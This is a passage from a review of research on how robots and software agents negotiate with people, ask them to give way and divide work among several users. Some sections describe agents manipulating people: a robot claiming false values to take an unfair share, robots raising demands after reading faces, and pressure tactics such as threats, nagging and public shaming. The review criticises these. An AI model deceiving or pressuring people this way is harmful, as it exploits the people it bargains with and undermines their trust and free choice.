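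People and guarded agents together earned significantly less than people and open agents. More of their negotiations ran out of time, which left both sides with 4 points, so secrecy hurt the agent as well as the person. People sent more messages to the guarded agents, so the problem was not a lack of conversation.

Nasty agents were more likely than nice ones to outscore the person. The agent that was both nice and open was the only one to trail on average, though this could be chance. A designer who cared only about the agent's lead would choose a nasty one, but each person met the agent only once, so the study can't show whether people would put up with a nasty partner every day.

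### Bargaining with a robot in the room

Researchers at Özyeğin University in Istanbul have run a series of experiments on spoken negotiation with humanoid robots. *Let's Negotiate with Jennifer!* (2021) describes an early system. In *Would you imagine yourself negotiating with a robot, Jennifer?* (2022), Aydoğan, Keskin and Çakan found that a robot earned more when it imitated the person's bidding than when it lowered its demands over time. When the robot imitated the person, its gestures also affected the outcome.

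The robot in Keskin, Çakan and Aydogan (2025), *An Adaptive Emotion-Aware Strategy for Human-Agent Negotiation*, combines both tactics. It chooses what share of its maximum payoff to aim for in its next offer by taking a weighted average of two targets, one based on time and one based on the person's behaviour. If t is the fraction of the time that has passed, the time-based target has a weight of t² and the behaviour-based target has a weight of 1 − t². The time-based target falls from 0.9 at the start to 0.4 at the deadline. The behaviour-based target starts from the robot's last offer, and goes down if the person has been conceding and up if they have been demanding more.

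Suppose that halfway through a negotiation, the robot's time-based target is 0.675. Its last offer was worth 0.8 to it, and the person's recent offers have improved the robot's payoff by 0.1. The robot returns three quarters of that concession at this stage, so its behaviour-based target is 0.725. The time-based target has a weight of one quarter and the behaviour-based target a weight of three quarters, which gives a combined target of about 0.71.

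A second version of the robot also watched the person's face through a camera. It raised its target when the person looked pleased and lowered it when they looked sad or angry. To guard against faked expressions, it gave more weight to the face when the person's bidding also responded to the robot's moves.

Twenty-eight students bargained aloud with both versions, using a physical Nao robot. They divided four kinds of fruit, and the Nash solution, the deal that maximised the product of the payoffs, would have given each side 80% of its maximum. The version that read faces earned significantly more and needed an average of 15 offers, compared with 19 for the other version. However, it also estimated the person's preferences and could propose its estimate of the Nash solution when that would benefit it, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from reading faces.

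In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026) kept the bargaining strategy the same and changed only how the robot read faces. Sixty-six students negotiated with a Nao robot over an imaginary holiday that they had to share with it, and both sides scored zero if they failed to agree. The robot used a fixed model of facial expressions in one session and, in the other, a model that had adapted to the student's face during a practice negotiation and kept adapting.

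| Negotiation | Robot's strategy | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | No face reading | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Fruit | Face reading, with other additions | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Holiday | Fixed face model | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Holiday | Personalised face model | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The robot's gain from personalisation was small but statistically significant. Students also conceded in 37% of their moves instead of 28%. Their own scores did not change significantly, but the results are compatible with a loss of up to 0.03, which would be larger than the robot's gain. The deals came no closer to the Nash solution.

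It is also unclear whether the personalised model read faces better, because Keskin and colleagues had no independent measure of what the students felt. The personalised model's estimates of how excited people were varied much more than the fixed model's, so the robot may have done better just because it reacted more strongly.

### What a body changes

People can bargain harder when they meet a robot in person. *Effects of agent's embodiment in human-agent negotiations* (Çakan, Keskin and Aydoğan, 2023) compared a physical humanoid robot with a virtual replica of it. People took the negotiation more seriously with the physical robot, but they made more collaborative moves and reached significantly better joint outcomes with the virtual one.

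Differences between robots seem to matter less. Keskin, Akay and colleagues compared Nao with two other humanoid robots, Pepper and QT, in *You Look Nice, but I Am Here to Negotiate*. The robot's appearance affected people's attitudes to it but not the negotiation scores.

Even a picture of a body can affect how people value their outcomes. In Hale, Schweitzer and Gratch (2024), *Pitfalls of Embodiment in Human-Agent Experiment Design*, women valued their outcomes less when a software agent appeared to be male than when it had no body, and men valued theirs more. IAGO's agents in the 2017 experiment all had a male face and the name Brad, so some of their effects might differ with another face or none.

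A robot's physical body may help it build rapport in a negotiation. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), people negotiated the price of an item with a text agent, a voice agent and a robot. Four participants thought the robot was the best at building the connection needed for a successful negotiation, though it was not the most convenient to use.

### Dividing up physical work by talking

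When a person and a robot bargain during physical work, the robot may turn out to be unable to do its share. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MICoBot, a system built for this situation. The person and the robot have a list of steps to complete, and either can propose who does what.

MICoBot estimates how long the robot would need for each step, counting likely failures as lost time. It learned these estimates in simulation. A language model estimates the person's time, and the system adds the time to walk to the objects. It then multiplies the person's time by α/p, where α sets how much more a minute of the person's effort counts than a minute of the robot's, and p is the probability that the person will agree to help. Another language model estimates p from the tone of the conversation so far.

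Suppose α is 2 and a step would take the person 20 seconds and the robot 120. If p is 0.8, the person's adjusted cost is 50, so the robot asks for help. If the person refuses and p falls to 0.25, the adjusted cost rises to 160, which is more than 120, so the robot tries the step itself. The system also treats the person's requests, such as wanting the robot to fetch the scissors, as constraints. When no division of the work satisfies all the constraints, the system drops the most recent one and explains what the robot can't do.

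One conversation in the user study was a small negotiation. The robot asked the person to open a package with scissors, and the person replied that there were no scissors on the table. The robot offered to bring them if the person would do the cutting. The person countered that the robot should do both. The robot agreed to fetch the scissors but said that it couldn't cut, and the person accepted.

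Eighteen people each worked with a physical robot on one of three household tasks, such as packing a gift box. They sat on a couch and could do their own work. Each person tried both MICoBot and a version in which a language model made all the decisions.

| | MICoBot | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task completed | 78% | 28% |
| Steps the person did | 40% | 18% |
| Requests for help per trial | 2.9 | 0.9 |
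| People who preferred it | 78% | 22% |

Dialogue raised acceptance of MICoBot's requests from 55% to 86%, compared with a rise from 70% to 75% for the language model alone. But the language model had no estimate of the robot's chance of success at each step, and it often assigned the robot steps it couldn't do. Much of MICoBot's advantage probably came from asking at the right times. In simulation, performance fell sharply when only the person could start a conversation, but only slightly when only the robot could.

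MICoBot measures effort in time, so a minute of cleaning counts the same as a minute of decorating. A person who hates one and enjoys the other has to say so, because the system doesn't look for trades in which each side gives up something it values less for something it values more.

Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, let people choose their own work and had the robot adapt to their choices. In their main experiment, 14 people each worked with a physical robot arm to assemble two figures from 14 coloured pieces. In one condition, people chose which pieces to place and instructed the robot in ordinary language, such as "Finish the left figure, I'll do the right one". In the other, a screen assigned pieces to both the person and the robot.

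The robot chooses the available piece with the lowest score. The score is the product of several factors, including a distance factor that is higher for pieces closer to the person's hand. A language model sets another, the preference factor, to 0.01 for pieces the person wants the robot to place, 100 for pieces the person wants to place themselves, and 1 for the rest. If the person asks the robot to place a nearby piece with a distance factor of 0.9, the piece's score drops to 0.009, so the robot takes it before a more distant piece that has a distance factor of 0.2 and no stated preference.

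Twelve of the 14 participants preferred choosing for themselves. They found the robot's choices clearer and more predictable, felt less frustrated and finished sooner. They also did more of the work, placing 8.7 pieces on average instead of the 7 the screen assigned them, which may partly explain why they finished sooner. One participant preferred the assigned roles and trusted the robot to have a good strategy without knowing what it was.

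The system interpreted every spoken request correctly, but the pieces had distinctive colours and shapes, and an experimenter recorded by hand what each person was doing. The robot also finished its current piece before acting on a request. This delay matters little with a puzzle, but a kitchen robot asked to move might first finish cleaning under the cook's feet.

### How bargaining can go wrong

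A robot that misreads what someone wants may make the wrong concession. If it mistakes a frown of concentration for anger, for example, it will lower its demands unnecessarily. A robot can also misunderstand what people say. While packing the gift box, one person asked MICoBot's robot to hold the toy car while they straightened the tissue paper. The robot instead asked for help with the lid and then said it couldn't wrap the ribbons. IAGO's agents reduce this risk by asking people to confirm their favourite item and pointing out contradictory statements.

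Conceding everything is also a mistake, although it can look polite. The robot in the puzzle experiment gave way whenever it could, which worked because nobody lost anything if the person placed a particular piece. In the warehouse, a robot that gave up the bench, the lift and the bay would fill no extra orders, which is worse than its fallback, while the worker would fill 10. Together they would fill 10 extra orders instead of 15, and the contractor would soon replace the robot with one that bargains harder.

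Zhang, Lesser and Wagner make a related argument in *How Cooperative Should I Be?* about software agents that work for the same organisation. A fully cooperative agent would have to consider everyone's payoffs and the state of all the organisation's goals, which it can't do with limited information, so they argue that partial cooperation may serve the organisation better. Similarly, a robot that drops its own task whenever someone asks it to may neglect a person who is absent.

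The opposite danger is that a robot uses what it learns against the person. Suppose the warehouse robot discovers that the worker values the bench, the lift and the bay at 6, 3 and 1, and claims to have the same values. It could then offer her five sixths of the bench and keep everything else. By the stated values, each side gets 5, which looks fair, but by its true values the robot gets about 9.2. The worker would have had 7.5 if both had been honest.

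Reading faces raises a subtler version of this problem. The robot in the fruit negotiation demanded more when people looked pleased, yet they rated it significantly higher on caring about their preferences than the version that couldn't see their faces. They gave both versions similar, middling ratings for adjusting offers to their emotions. People can keep quiet about how much they like an offer, but few can control their expressions for ten minutes, especially if they don't know it matters. A robot that reads faces should at least tell people so, and its designers could let it use the information to find better trades but not to raise its demands.

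Bargaining also takes time and attention. Merlo and colleagues describe an earlier system in which workers accepted or rejected each proposed assignment through augmented reality, and warn that constant confirmation interrupts the work and becomes tedious. MICoBot groups small steps into larger ones so that there is less to discuss. Even so, negotiating makes sense only if the possible gain justifies the time and attention it takes. A cleaning robot that needs someone to step aside for a few seconds will usually do better to ask than to negotiate.

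## How a robot can ask a person to give way

When a cleaning robot reaches a cook with a hot pan, one of them has to yield immediately, with no time to negotiate. This is a game of chicken, where a standoff is the worst outcome for both. The robot can wait, work around her or ask her to move. If it asks, the wording may affect her compliance, meaning whether she does as asked.

### Five ways to handle a conflict

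Psychologists describe people's habits in such situations with the dual concern model. It has five conflict styles, which depend on how much a person cares about their own goals and how much they care about the other side's.

| Style | Concern for self | Concern for the other | What a kitchen robot might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | High | Low | Insist that the cook leave |
| Collaborating | High | High | Ask what she needs and look for a plan that suits both |
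| Compromising | Medium | Medium | Clean half the floor now and half after dinner |
| Accommodating | Low | High | Go away until she has finished |
| Avoiding | Low | Low | Stop and do nothing about the conflict |

A social weight can't capture all these differences, because it only compares a robot's concern for its partner with its concern for itself. A robot that cared a lot about both its own goal and its partner's could have the same weight of 1 as a robot that cared little about either, but the first would look for a solution and the second would just stop.

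Babel and colleagues regard accommodating and avoiding as ineffective, since neither gets the robot's task done. Yet cleaning robots today usually just wait when they meet an obstacle. The researchers wanted robots to be assertive, meaning that a robot states its own goal confidently and cooperatively, without threats. Among people, negotiators who compete claim more for themselves, while those who collaborate or compromise produce better joint results. Assertiveness can be competitive or collaborative, depending on whether the speaker respects the other side's goal.

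### Fifteen strategies

To find out what an assertive robot should say, Babel and colleagues borrowed methods that people use on each other. Some use reasoning, such as explaining the task or pointing out its benefits. Others use emotion (a joke or a plea for sympathy), physical distance (driving closer) or politeness (an appeal, an apology or thanks).

The remaining strategies use social pressure. Commands and threats rely on authority. Nagging works because the annoyance stops when the person gives in. A robot can also draw the attention of bystanders or use the "foot-in-the-door" technique of making a small request before the real one. In the kitchen, the robot first asked the person to step aside and then to leave the room.

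Babel and colleagues tested fifteen strategies in each of two online experiments, including a baseline in which the robot only waited. In one, 61 people watched short videos of a large industrial cleaning robot, a small Roomba vacuum cleaner, the humanoid robot Pepper, and a person pushing the industrial machine. They then imagined that they were in a hurry, putting luggage into a locker at a train station, and were in a cleaner's way. In the other, 93 people imagined preparing for a party that would start in 15 minutes while a robot tried to vacuum the kitchen. They saw videos of Roomba, Pepper and another humanoid, TIAGo, and also imagined a household member and a domestic help behaving the same way. In this second experiment, the robot always said that it wanted to go on vacuuming, even in the baseline.

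Participants read what the robot would do or say and chose how they would respond. Each person judged five strategies, so only about 20 people judged each one at the station and about 32 at home. The table summarises reactions to some of the strategies. "Accepted" means people found the strategy about as acceptable as waiting.

| Strategy | Example | Station | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | "Would you please clear the way for me?" | Accepted | Accepted |
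| Showing the benefit | Cleaning will give you a clean station | Accepted | Accepted |
| Plea for sympathy | "I'm just a poor cleaner" | Less trusted than other gentle strategies | Better accepted from a household member than from a robot |
| Approach | Driving closer and stopping at a safe distance | Best accepted from Roomba | Accepted |
| Command | "Step aside!" | Not accepted | Not accepted |
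| Threat | Calling security, or going on strike | Not accepted | Not accepted |

Babel and colleagues expected rude strategies to get more compliance but less acceptance, and found that these strategies got less of both. At the station, 41% of people said they would move for a robot that grew louder so that others noticed, and 86% for one that offered to thank them in front of others. Small changes in wording also mattered. At home, only 26% would leave for a robot that said "Thank you for leaving the kitchen", about as few as for the rude strategies, but people rated a humbler version of the same thanks much better.

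Some people resisted on purpose, which psychologists call reactance, a defiant response to a perceived threat to one's freedom. About a tenth of participants at the station refused outright to move for a robot that threatened or nagged them, and about a third refused a command or threat from a robot at home. Nine people said they would switch the home robot off. Threats and nagging also caused the most fear.

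The figures for home understate how cooperative people were. The foot-in-the-door technique, for example, had a compliance rate of 46%, which excludes people who would finish their own task and then give way. Finishing first was the usual choice at home, and it is reasonable for a cook with a pan on the stove.

Babel and colleagues attribute the differences between the settings to social position. At the station, the robot represents the cleaning company and the passenger is a guest, but at home the robot is a servant. This may be why compliance was unrelated to acceptance at the station, where people would move for a robot whose behaviour they disliked. At home, people complied more when they found the robot's strategy acceptable.

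The finer rankings are less reliable. Babel and colleagues describe humour at the station as neither effective nor accepted, but include it in their recommendations. The samples are also small, and it is easy to say that one would step aside in an imaginary station.

### Asking twice and asking again

People rarely give up after one request, and they often begin politely and become firmer. Members of the same group tested this pattern in virtual reality. Fifty-seven people were sorting dishes against the clock in a simulated kitchen when a humanoid robot came in to clean. The robot stated its goal and made a request, then a different one ten seconds later if the person hadn't moved. Each request was an appeal, a command or a mention of the benefit, and the experiment covered every pairing in both orders. A control group heard only the goal.

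In the first encounter, people found the robot more acceptable, polite and trustworthy when it began politely than when it began with a command. These differences disappeared in the second encounter. Compliance did not differ reliably between the sequences, but with only seven to nine people in each group, the experiment could have missed even a large effect.

People who moved after a single appeal also rated the robot better than those who refused and then heard a command. The command probably explains part of this, but people who step aside immediately may already have liked the robot better. Still, using the command only after a refusal spares cooperative people from hearing it.

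A later online study followed 103 people through six encounters with a robot over two sessions. The robot appealed, commanded, or played down its request as a small one, and it either thanked people for complying or didn't. Playing down the request and then thanking people was the most effective combination, and the only one with which people said they would comply about as readily for the robot as for a household member. People also came to trust the robot more over time.

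A robot that plays down its request is telling the person that moving will be little trouble. This presumably works only as long as it is true. If a robot has twice promised a cook it would be quick and then left them standing in the hall for ten minutes, the cook will not believe it a third time.

### What people expect of a robot

The wording of a request may matter less than what people already expect from the robot. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) showed 335 people videos of a humanoid delivery robot at a lift that had room for only one of them. The participants imagined they were in a hurry and carrying heavy shopping. If the robot went first, they had to wait 30 seconds at their screens.

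The researchers told some participants that the robot was submissive and would give priority to people. They told others that it was dominant and would not always do so. In the first encounter the robot said nothing. In the next, it either appealed to participants or commanded them to let it go first, adding that it had to deliver food before the food got cold. Participants chose whether to let the robot go first, and then saw it enter or wait regardless of their choice. The table gives the percentage who chose to let it go first, without a request and then with one.

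| What people expected | What the robot did | Appeal | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant robot | Went first | 48% → 83% | 40% → 65% |
| Submissive robot | Waited | 38% → 68% | 34% → 50% |
| Submissive robot | Went first | 34% → 62% | 34% → 56% |

Asking seems to help, although the request always came in the later encounter, so familiarity may have contributed. Babel and colleagues conclude that appeals were better accepted than commands but no more effective, because the difference in compliance was not significant in any row. However, compliance was higher with appeals in all three rows, by an average of 14 percentage points, which suggests that politeness does increase compliance.

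The robot was most successful when people expected it to be dominant and it asked politely. Most participants who expected a submissive robot said they would give way more readily to a human courier who behaved the same way than to the robot, by 18 to 22 points in three of the four groups. Babel and colleagues therefore suggest that better manners may not be enough, and that society may need to reconsider the low status of robots that do people's jobs.

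The 83% figure is weak evidence for that proposal. These participants knew that the robot might not give way, and they had just watched it enter the lift first. In a game of chicken, the best response to a player who won't stop is to stop. Many may have let the robot go first because they saw no point in competing with it, without thinking that it deserved priority. People who had chosen to go first, but found that the robot went in ahead of them, reported about twice as much reactance as those who had let it go.

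### Meeting a robot at a door

Physical robots have had mixed success in claiming the right of way. Thomas (2019), in *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, describes an experiment in which a person and a robot were trying to go through the same doorway in opposite directions. The robot used its movements, not speech, to show whether it was yielding or claiming the door.

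Its behaviour was based on an earlier method for two robots that meet in a corridor. Both back away until one reaches the distance it treats as safe. A more "aggressive" robot has a shorter safe distance, so it stops retreating sooner and starts to advance. The other robot can't reach its own safe distance while the first keeps advancing, so it backs out of the corridor. The doorway version had to work with people, who don't follow these rules.

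According to Babel and colleagues, people respected the robot's right of way in only about half of the encounters. Participants focused on what would end the deadlock fastest for them, and some wanted the robot to ask aloud. The result is a useful check on the online studies, in which participants didn't meet a physical robot or need to get through a door.

Thomas thinks people may also fail to see a robot as someone they can wrong. He imagines a driver who reaches a four-way stop just after an empty self-driving car. The law gives the car priority, but the driver may feel that going first would disrespect nobody. People may exploit cooperative software agents for a similar reason, and a polite gesture would do little to change that feeling.

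Vaughan and Thomas (2019), in *Right of Way, Assertiveness and Social Recognition in Human-Robot Doorway Interaction*, redesigned the robot to be more communicative and assertive, and to reciprocate. It decided for itself who had the right of way and acted on that decision confidently. The redesign polarised participants, a reaction that Thomas calls "agency alienation". Average ratings alone could hide this split, because strong approval and strong dislike can average out to a mild score.

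A robot can also signal too much. In Knight (2017), 28 people encountered a robotic chair that paused, moved from side to side or moved forwards and back to ask them to let it pass. After the first encounter, how much a gesture communicated was no longer the best predictor of whether people yielded, and they preferred the politer gestures. Once people know the chair is trying to get past, a more emphatic signal may only feel pushy.

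Thomas found a similar problem when he asked 26 people to play Tetris while monitoring simulated robots on another screen. In one condition, the robots chirped when they had to wait, and people fixed faults faster. But half the participants preferred the silent version, some because the noise distracted them. As Thomas points out, the chirps showed that the robots needed help but gave people no reason to provide it.

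### Asking or explaining

A robot that needs to enter someone's personal space can ask permission, explain itself, do both or do neither. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) compares all four in a study at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Twenty people each solved a dot-to-dot puzzle at a table, with a line of red tape around them about a metre away. The researchers told them that no robot should cross the tape. An experimenter then had a Pepper robot approach to "scan" the puzzle, which required it to come within about half a metre.

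In two conditions, the robot stopped and asked if it could cross the line, and in the other two it crossed without asking. In one condition of each pair, it also explained that it had to come closer to get information it needed. After each encounter, people answered six questions about their trust in the robot.

Participants trusted the robot significantly more when it asked. The explanation made no significant difference, with or without a request. In interviews, participants said being asked gave them control and showed respect for their boundaries. One was offended when the robot crossed first and explained why afterwards, and hesitated to show it the puzzle.

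The experiment was a harsh test of entering without asking, because the robot broke a rule that the researchers had just announced. It was also a poor test of explanations. When the robot didn't ask, it explained itself only after crossing the line, and some participants said an earlier explanation would have helped. When it did ask, the task was so simple that people learned little from the robot's reason. A robot with a less obvious purpose might gain more from explaining it, if it does so while the person can still object.

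### When a robot should press its claim

Getting people to move is a good result only if they are the ones who should move. Suppose the kitchen robot's side loses 3 points if the robot waits. Half the time, the cook is only waiting for water to boil, and she loses 1 point by moving. The other half, she has a sauce on the stove that will burn if she leaves it, and she loses 8 points by moving. Only the cook can tell which is the case.

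| Robot's approach | Compliance | Average cost to both |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits | None | 3 |
| Asks, and she moves if that costs less | 50% | 2 |
| Makes a threat that always works | 100% | 4.5 |

The threat has the worst result even though she always complies, because she moves even when that means the sauce burns. The appeal works best because she can refuse it. This depends on her knowing how much harm the delay would do and giving that harm full weight, which people may not do for a machine. The robot can at least explain honestly how much harm to expect.

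The same reasoning counts against pressure that makes refusal hard. Babel and colleagues write in the lift study that people should perhaps always be able to refuse without fearing consequences such as shame. That principle is hard to reconcile with the station strategy that had the highest compliance rate they report, 86%. In that strategy, the robot pointed out that others would notice if the person helped. Some of the people who complied may have had good reasons to stay put but didn't want to look unhelpful.

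Some people can't give way when asked, or can do so only with great difficulty. A person who can't stand for long may need the lift more urgently than a robot delivering a hot meal, and a passenger in a crowd may have nowhere to step. Babel and colleagues recommend that a robot check whether someone has the space, time and physical ability to move before asking. Friedman (2020) argues that a robot seeking help to move through a crowd should also get the right amount of attention at the right time.

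A robot may still be justified in insisting sometimes, because one that always defers may never finish its work in a busy station, and a delay could do serious harm if it is carrying urgent medicine. But the operator decides which deliveries the robot describes as urgent, and a delivery company has an incentive to include every meal. A hospital could reasonably reserve priority for certain deliveries and visibly mark the robots that carry them.

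*COMMET* gives household robots alternatives to asking someone to move. If a person occupies the space or object a robot needs, the robot can wait, speak to them, find another place or object, or ask its user for instructions. *COMMET* also covers some conflicts that asking someone to give way would do little to resolve, such as a full container or a closed door.

To choose among the options, *COMMET* uses the user's answers to 20 sample conflicts. For each one, the user picks a response and rates its urgency on three levels. A language model then predicts what the user would want in a new situation. Tests so far have mainly measured whether the system recognises conflicts. Its best version identified 77% of those in recorded scenes, so a robot that relied on it would sometimes fail to detect that it was in someone's way and carry on.

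A more basic limitation is that the system measures only the user's urgency. In one of its examples, a user has told the robot to put an apple in the sink, but someone else is washing their hands there. If the user is in a hurry, the preferred response is to tell the other person to leave. That person may be in a hurry too, but the system doesn't account for this because they didn't fill in the questionnaire.

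## How a robot handles several people with different goals

Two people sometimes need the same thing at once, like the sink in the example from *COMMET*. A robot that works for both has to favour one person's wish over the other's, and it can't settle the conflict by giving up something of its own.

In a team of three, two members can also side against the third. Suppose two workers and a robot can fill 15 extra orders a shift together, and any two of them can fill 12. An equal split gives each member 5, but any two could leave the third out and get 6 each. No other split prevents this, because every pair would need at least 12 orders between them to stay. The three pairs' shares would then add up to at least 36, which counts each member twice, so the team would need at least 18 orders, and it has only 15.

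Free riding, or benefiting from a shared result without contributing to it, is also easier in a larger group. Each member bears only part of the loss from their own lack of effort, and the others may not know who held back.

There is little research on teams of humans and robots whose members have different goals. *Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams* (Prada, Homan and van Kleef, 2024) points out that most studies look at how a person relates to an agent, even when both belong to a larger group. Trust in a team depends not only on its members but also on how it divides tasks and makes decisions, so people may trust every member and still distrust the team.

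### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a household robot has an hour before guests arrive. The cook wants help in the kitchen and her flatmate wants the living room vacuumed. The robot has three possible plans, and both people get 0 if it does nothing.

| Plan | Cook | Flatmate | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the cook all hour | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Help the cook, then vacuum briefly | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
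| Divide the hour equally | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

A robot that maximises the total payoff spends the whole hour helping the cook, while one that protects the worst-off person divides the hour equally. The Nash bargaining solution favours the plan in between, which has the highest product of payoffs. The robot can calculate all three plans, but the payoffs don't determine which rule it should use.

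In *FairFRESH*, Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini (2026) applied these rules to software that recommends food from a shared pantry. They tested it on simulated households of two to six people, built from dietary survey data. In four-person households, the Nash rule reduced inequality by 42% compared with a simpler way of resolving clashes, and its recommendations matched people's recorded choices slightly better.

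Taking turns can help when a decision comes up often. If one shared dish is worth 6 to the cook and 2 to her flatmate, and another is worth 2 and 6, serving the same dish every night leaves one of them with 2. Alternating gives each an average of 4. In the simulations by Sathvik and colleagues, rotating shared meals over a week raised the worst-off member's payoff by 38% over the best single meal. A robot that vacuums every evening could take turns in the same way, but one choosing between two urgent requests can't.

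### Weighing people's reasons

People often find it easier to give reasons than numbers. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) use reasons to resolve conflicts between a patient and a caregiver. In their example, a robot guides an older adult through balance and mobility tests. When a test goes wrong, the patient and caregiver may disagree about whether to repeat it.

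The robot starts with what each person prefers, rejects or doesn't mind, their reasons, and its own observations. It first checks for a conflict, such as one person wanting an option that the other rejects. It then builds a network in which each reason supports or attacks an option or another reason. Every item in the network has a base score b between 0 and 1. Its net support E is the combined strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers, and its final strength is

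b + (1 − b) × E²/(1 + E²) if E is positive, and

b − b × E²/(1 + E²) otherwise.

The robot chooses the option with the greatest final strength. If options tie, it can ask for more information or use another criterion, such as efficiency.

Suppose the caregiver wants to repeat a test because the robot sometimes measures badly and because patients deserve a second chance, but the patient is short of time. With all base scores at 0.5, repeating has two arguments for it and one against, so its net support is 0.5 and its strength is 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot repeats the test. The patient then loses her balance, which supports a new argument against repeating, that she may fall. This argument has a strength of 0.6, so net support for repeating drops to −0.1. Repeating now has a strength of 0.495 and not repeating has 0.505, so the robot doesn't repeat the remaining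 tests.

The outcome depends as much on how the arguments are connected as on their scores, so whoever draws the network has some control over who wins. In the researchers' network, "I have another appointment" and "a family member is waiting" only strengthen the patient's argument that she is short of time. Adding both before she loses her balance would raise that argument from 0.5 to 0.75, still too weak to outweigh the caregiver's two reasons. If they counted as separate objections, the patient would win.

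Civit and colleagues developed the arguments with healthcare professionals and patients. They calculated the system's choice for every possible combination of arguments, but didn't test its decisions in a live trial. When the patient wanted to repeat a test and the caregiver didn't, the system chose to stop in 92% of 128 combinations. When the caregiver wanted to repeat it and the patient didn't, the system chose to stop in 83% of 262,144. These percentages don't predict how often a real clinic would stop a test. Any of four observations is enough to signal a risk of falling, so 15 of the 16 possible combinations of those observations include that risk, whereas most real patients might show no sign of it.

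### Settling an interruption

A robot in a public place may already be helping someone when another person asks for its help. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026), the robot negotiates on behalf of both people, so they don't have to talk to each other.

Users register through an app and rank, from 1 to 5, reasons for giving someone priority. The robot also needs to know which of these reasons apply to each user. In the main example, it is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy.

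| Reason for priority | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Has a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Is elderly | 2 | 4 |
| Is in a hurry | 3 | 3 |

The robot first offers one of Bob's reasons, his age. By Alice's rankings, his age scores 2 and her own reasons score 4 + 3 = 7, so the robot rejects the offer on her behalf. It then reveals one of Alice's reasons, her child. By Bob's rankings, her child scores 5 and his age scores 4, so the robot accepts on his behalf and stays with Alice. Each side gives way only if the other person's revealed reasons score higher by its own rankings. If neither side does, the robot falls back on a rule such as first come, first served. Emergencies covered by law or regulation override the negotiation.

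Reichert and colleagues tested the system with ten fictional users and a simulated robot. For each of the 45 possible pairs, they worked out by hand who should win when either user interrupted the other. The robot reached the expected result in all 90 cases. Separate speed tests mostly took between 1 and 1.6 seconds. These results show that the software follows the rule, but not that real people would accept its decisions.

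The researchers built only the two-person version. With more people, the robot could negotiate for one pair at a time, but it would need another rule to combine the results. For example, two newcomers might agree that one of them should go next, while Alice disagrees with both. Reichert and colleagues do not resolve this case. If the robot simply counted votes, newcomers could join together to outvote the person it was helping.

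### When a robot should join someone's plan

In both of these systems, the robot has no task of its own. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Ad-hoc Coalitions in Human-Robot Societies*, by Chakraborti, Meduri and colleagues, examines when a robot that does have its own task should team up with a person it hasn't planned with before. In the paper's search-and-rescue example, a commander needs a medical kit to treat people in a room, and the robot has to deliver a kit to the same room. If both go for the nearest kit, the commander gets there first and the robot's plan fails. One kit can serve both goals if they team up.

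The method needs each side's possible goals, the reward for each goal, and the cost of every action. For each pair of goals, it finds the lowest-cost separate and joint plans and subtracts their costs from the goals' rewards. It then searches for a pair of goals that forms an equilibrium, or for the pair with the highest total.

An equilibrium may not exist, so Chakraborti and colleagues limit how much the robot will give up. Suppose its best goal has a net value of 10 and its second-best has a net value of 7. The robot will accept a detour that reduces its net value by up to 3. If helping would reduce it by more, no coalition forms and each side follows its own plan. The researchers prove that, with this limit, the game always has an equilibrium in which the robot picks the goal that is best for it alone and the person responds with their best choice.

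The limit protects the robot's task but can rule out plans that would be better overall. A detour that leaves the robot 4 worse off and the commander 9 better off would improve the total by 5, yet the robot would refuse it. Below the limit, the commander can free ride by choosing a plan that leaves the robot 3 worse off and himself only 1 better off. Chakraborti and colleagues recognise free riding as a problem, particularly because their game favours the human. They also describe a version in which the person is unsure how the robot will plan. All of this work is theoretical, with no experiment. It models only two players, so it doesn't cover coalitions that leave someone out.

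### Dividing work fairly

People also have to want to join a team of robots. In *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (Habibian and Losey, 2022), robots divide the work so that a newcomer's role is both clear and fair. A division is "legible" if someone watching the robots move can infer who is supposed to do what. The robots calculate how likely an observer is to infer the right roles for each possible division and each way of moving, and choose the combination that makes the roles clearest. A division is fair if everyone does the same number of jobs or if everyone travels the same distance.

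In the first online study, 50 people watched videos of simulated teams. They guessed the roles more accurately when the team was legible than when it only aimed for speed, and they preferred to join the legible team. In one of the two tasks, they chose it 111 times out of 150. Another 50 people compared legible teams with teams that were both legible and fair. They chose the fair team 77% of the time when fairness meant an equal number of jobs, but 47% of the time when it meant equal distances. The 47% could be due to chance.

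Eleven people then worked with two physical robot arms to clear three tennis balls off a table. They identified their own ball more accurately with legible teams, though no faster, and preferred to keep working with those teams. They also preferred fair teams under both definitions of fairness. But the fair team had them pick up the nearest ball instead of the farthest, or one ball instead of two, so they may have preferred it because it was fair or just because it gave them less to do. A test in which the fair team gave people more work would separate the two explanations.

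Fairness between people matters when a robot hands out something they all want. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019), an algorithm decided which player controlled each block in a collaborative game of Tetris. It learned who played better and favoured that player, but guaranteed everyone a minimum share of 25%, 33% or 50%. Such a minimum is a compromise between maximising the total and protecting the worst-off. Weaker players trusted the system more with a minimum of 33% than with 25%, and team performance didn't differ significantly. Players didn't rate the larger minimums as fairer, though. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) also reports that fair distribution affected trust in an online study of this algorithm with 290 participants.

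### Agents that copy people in a group

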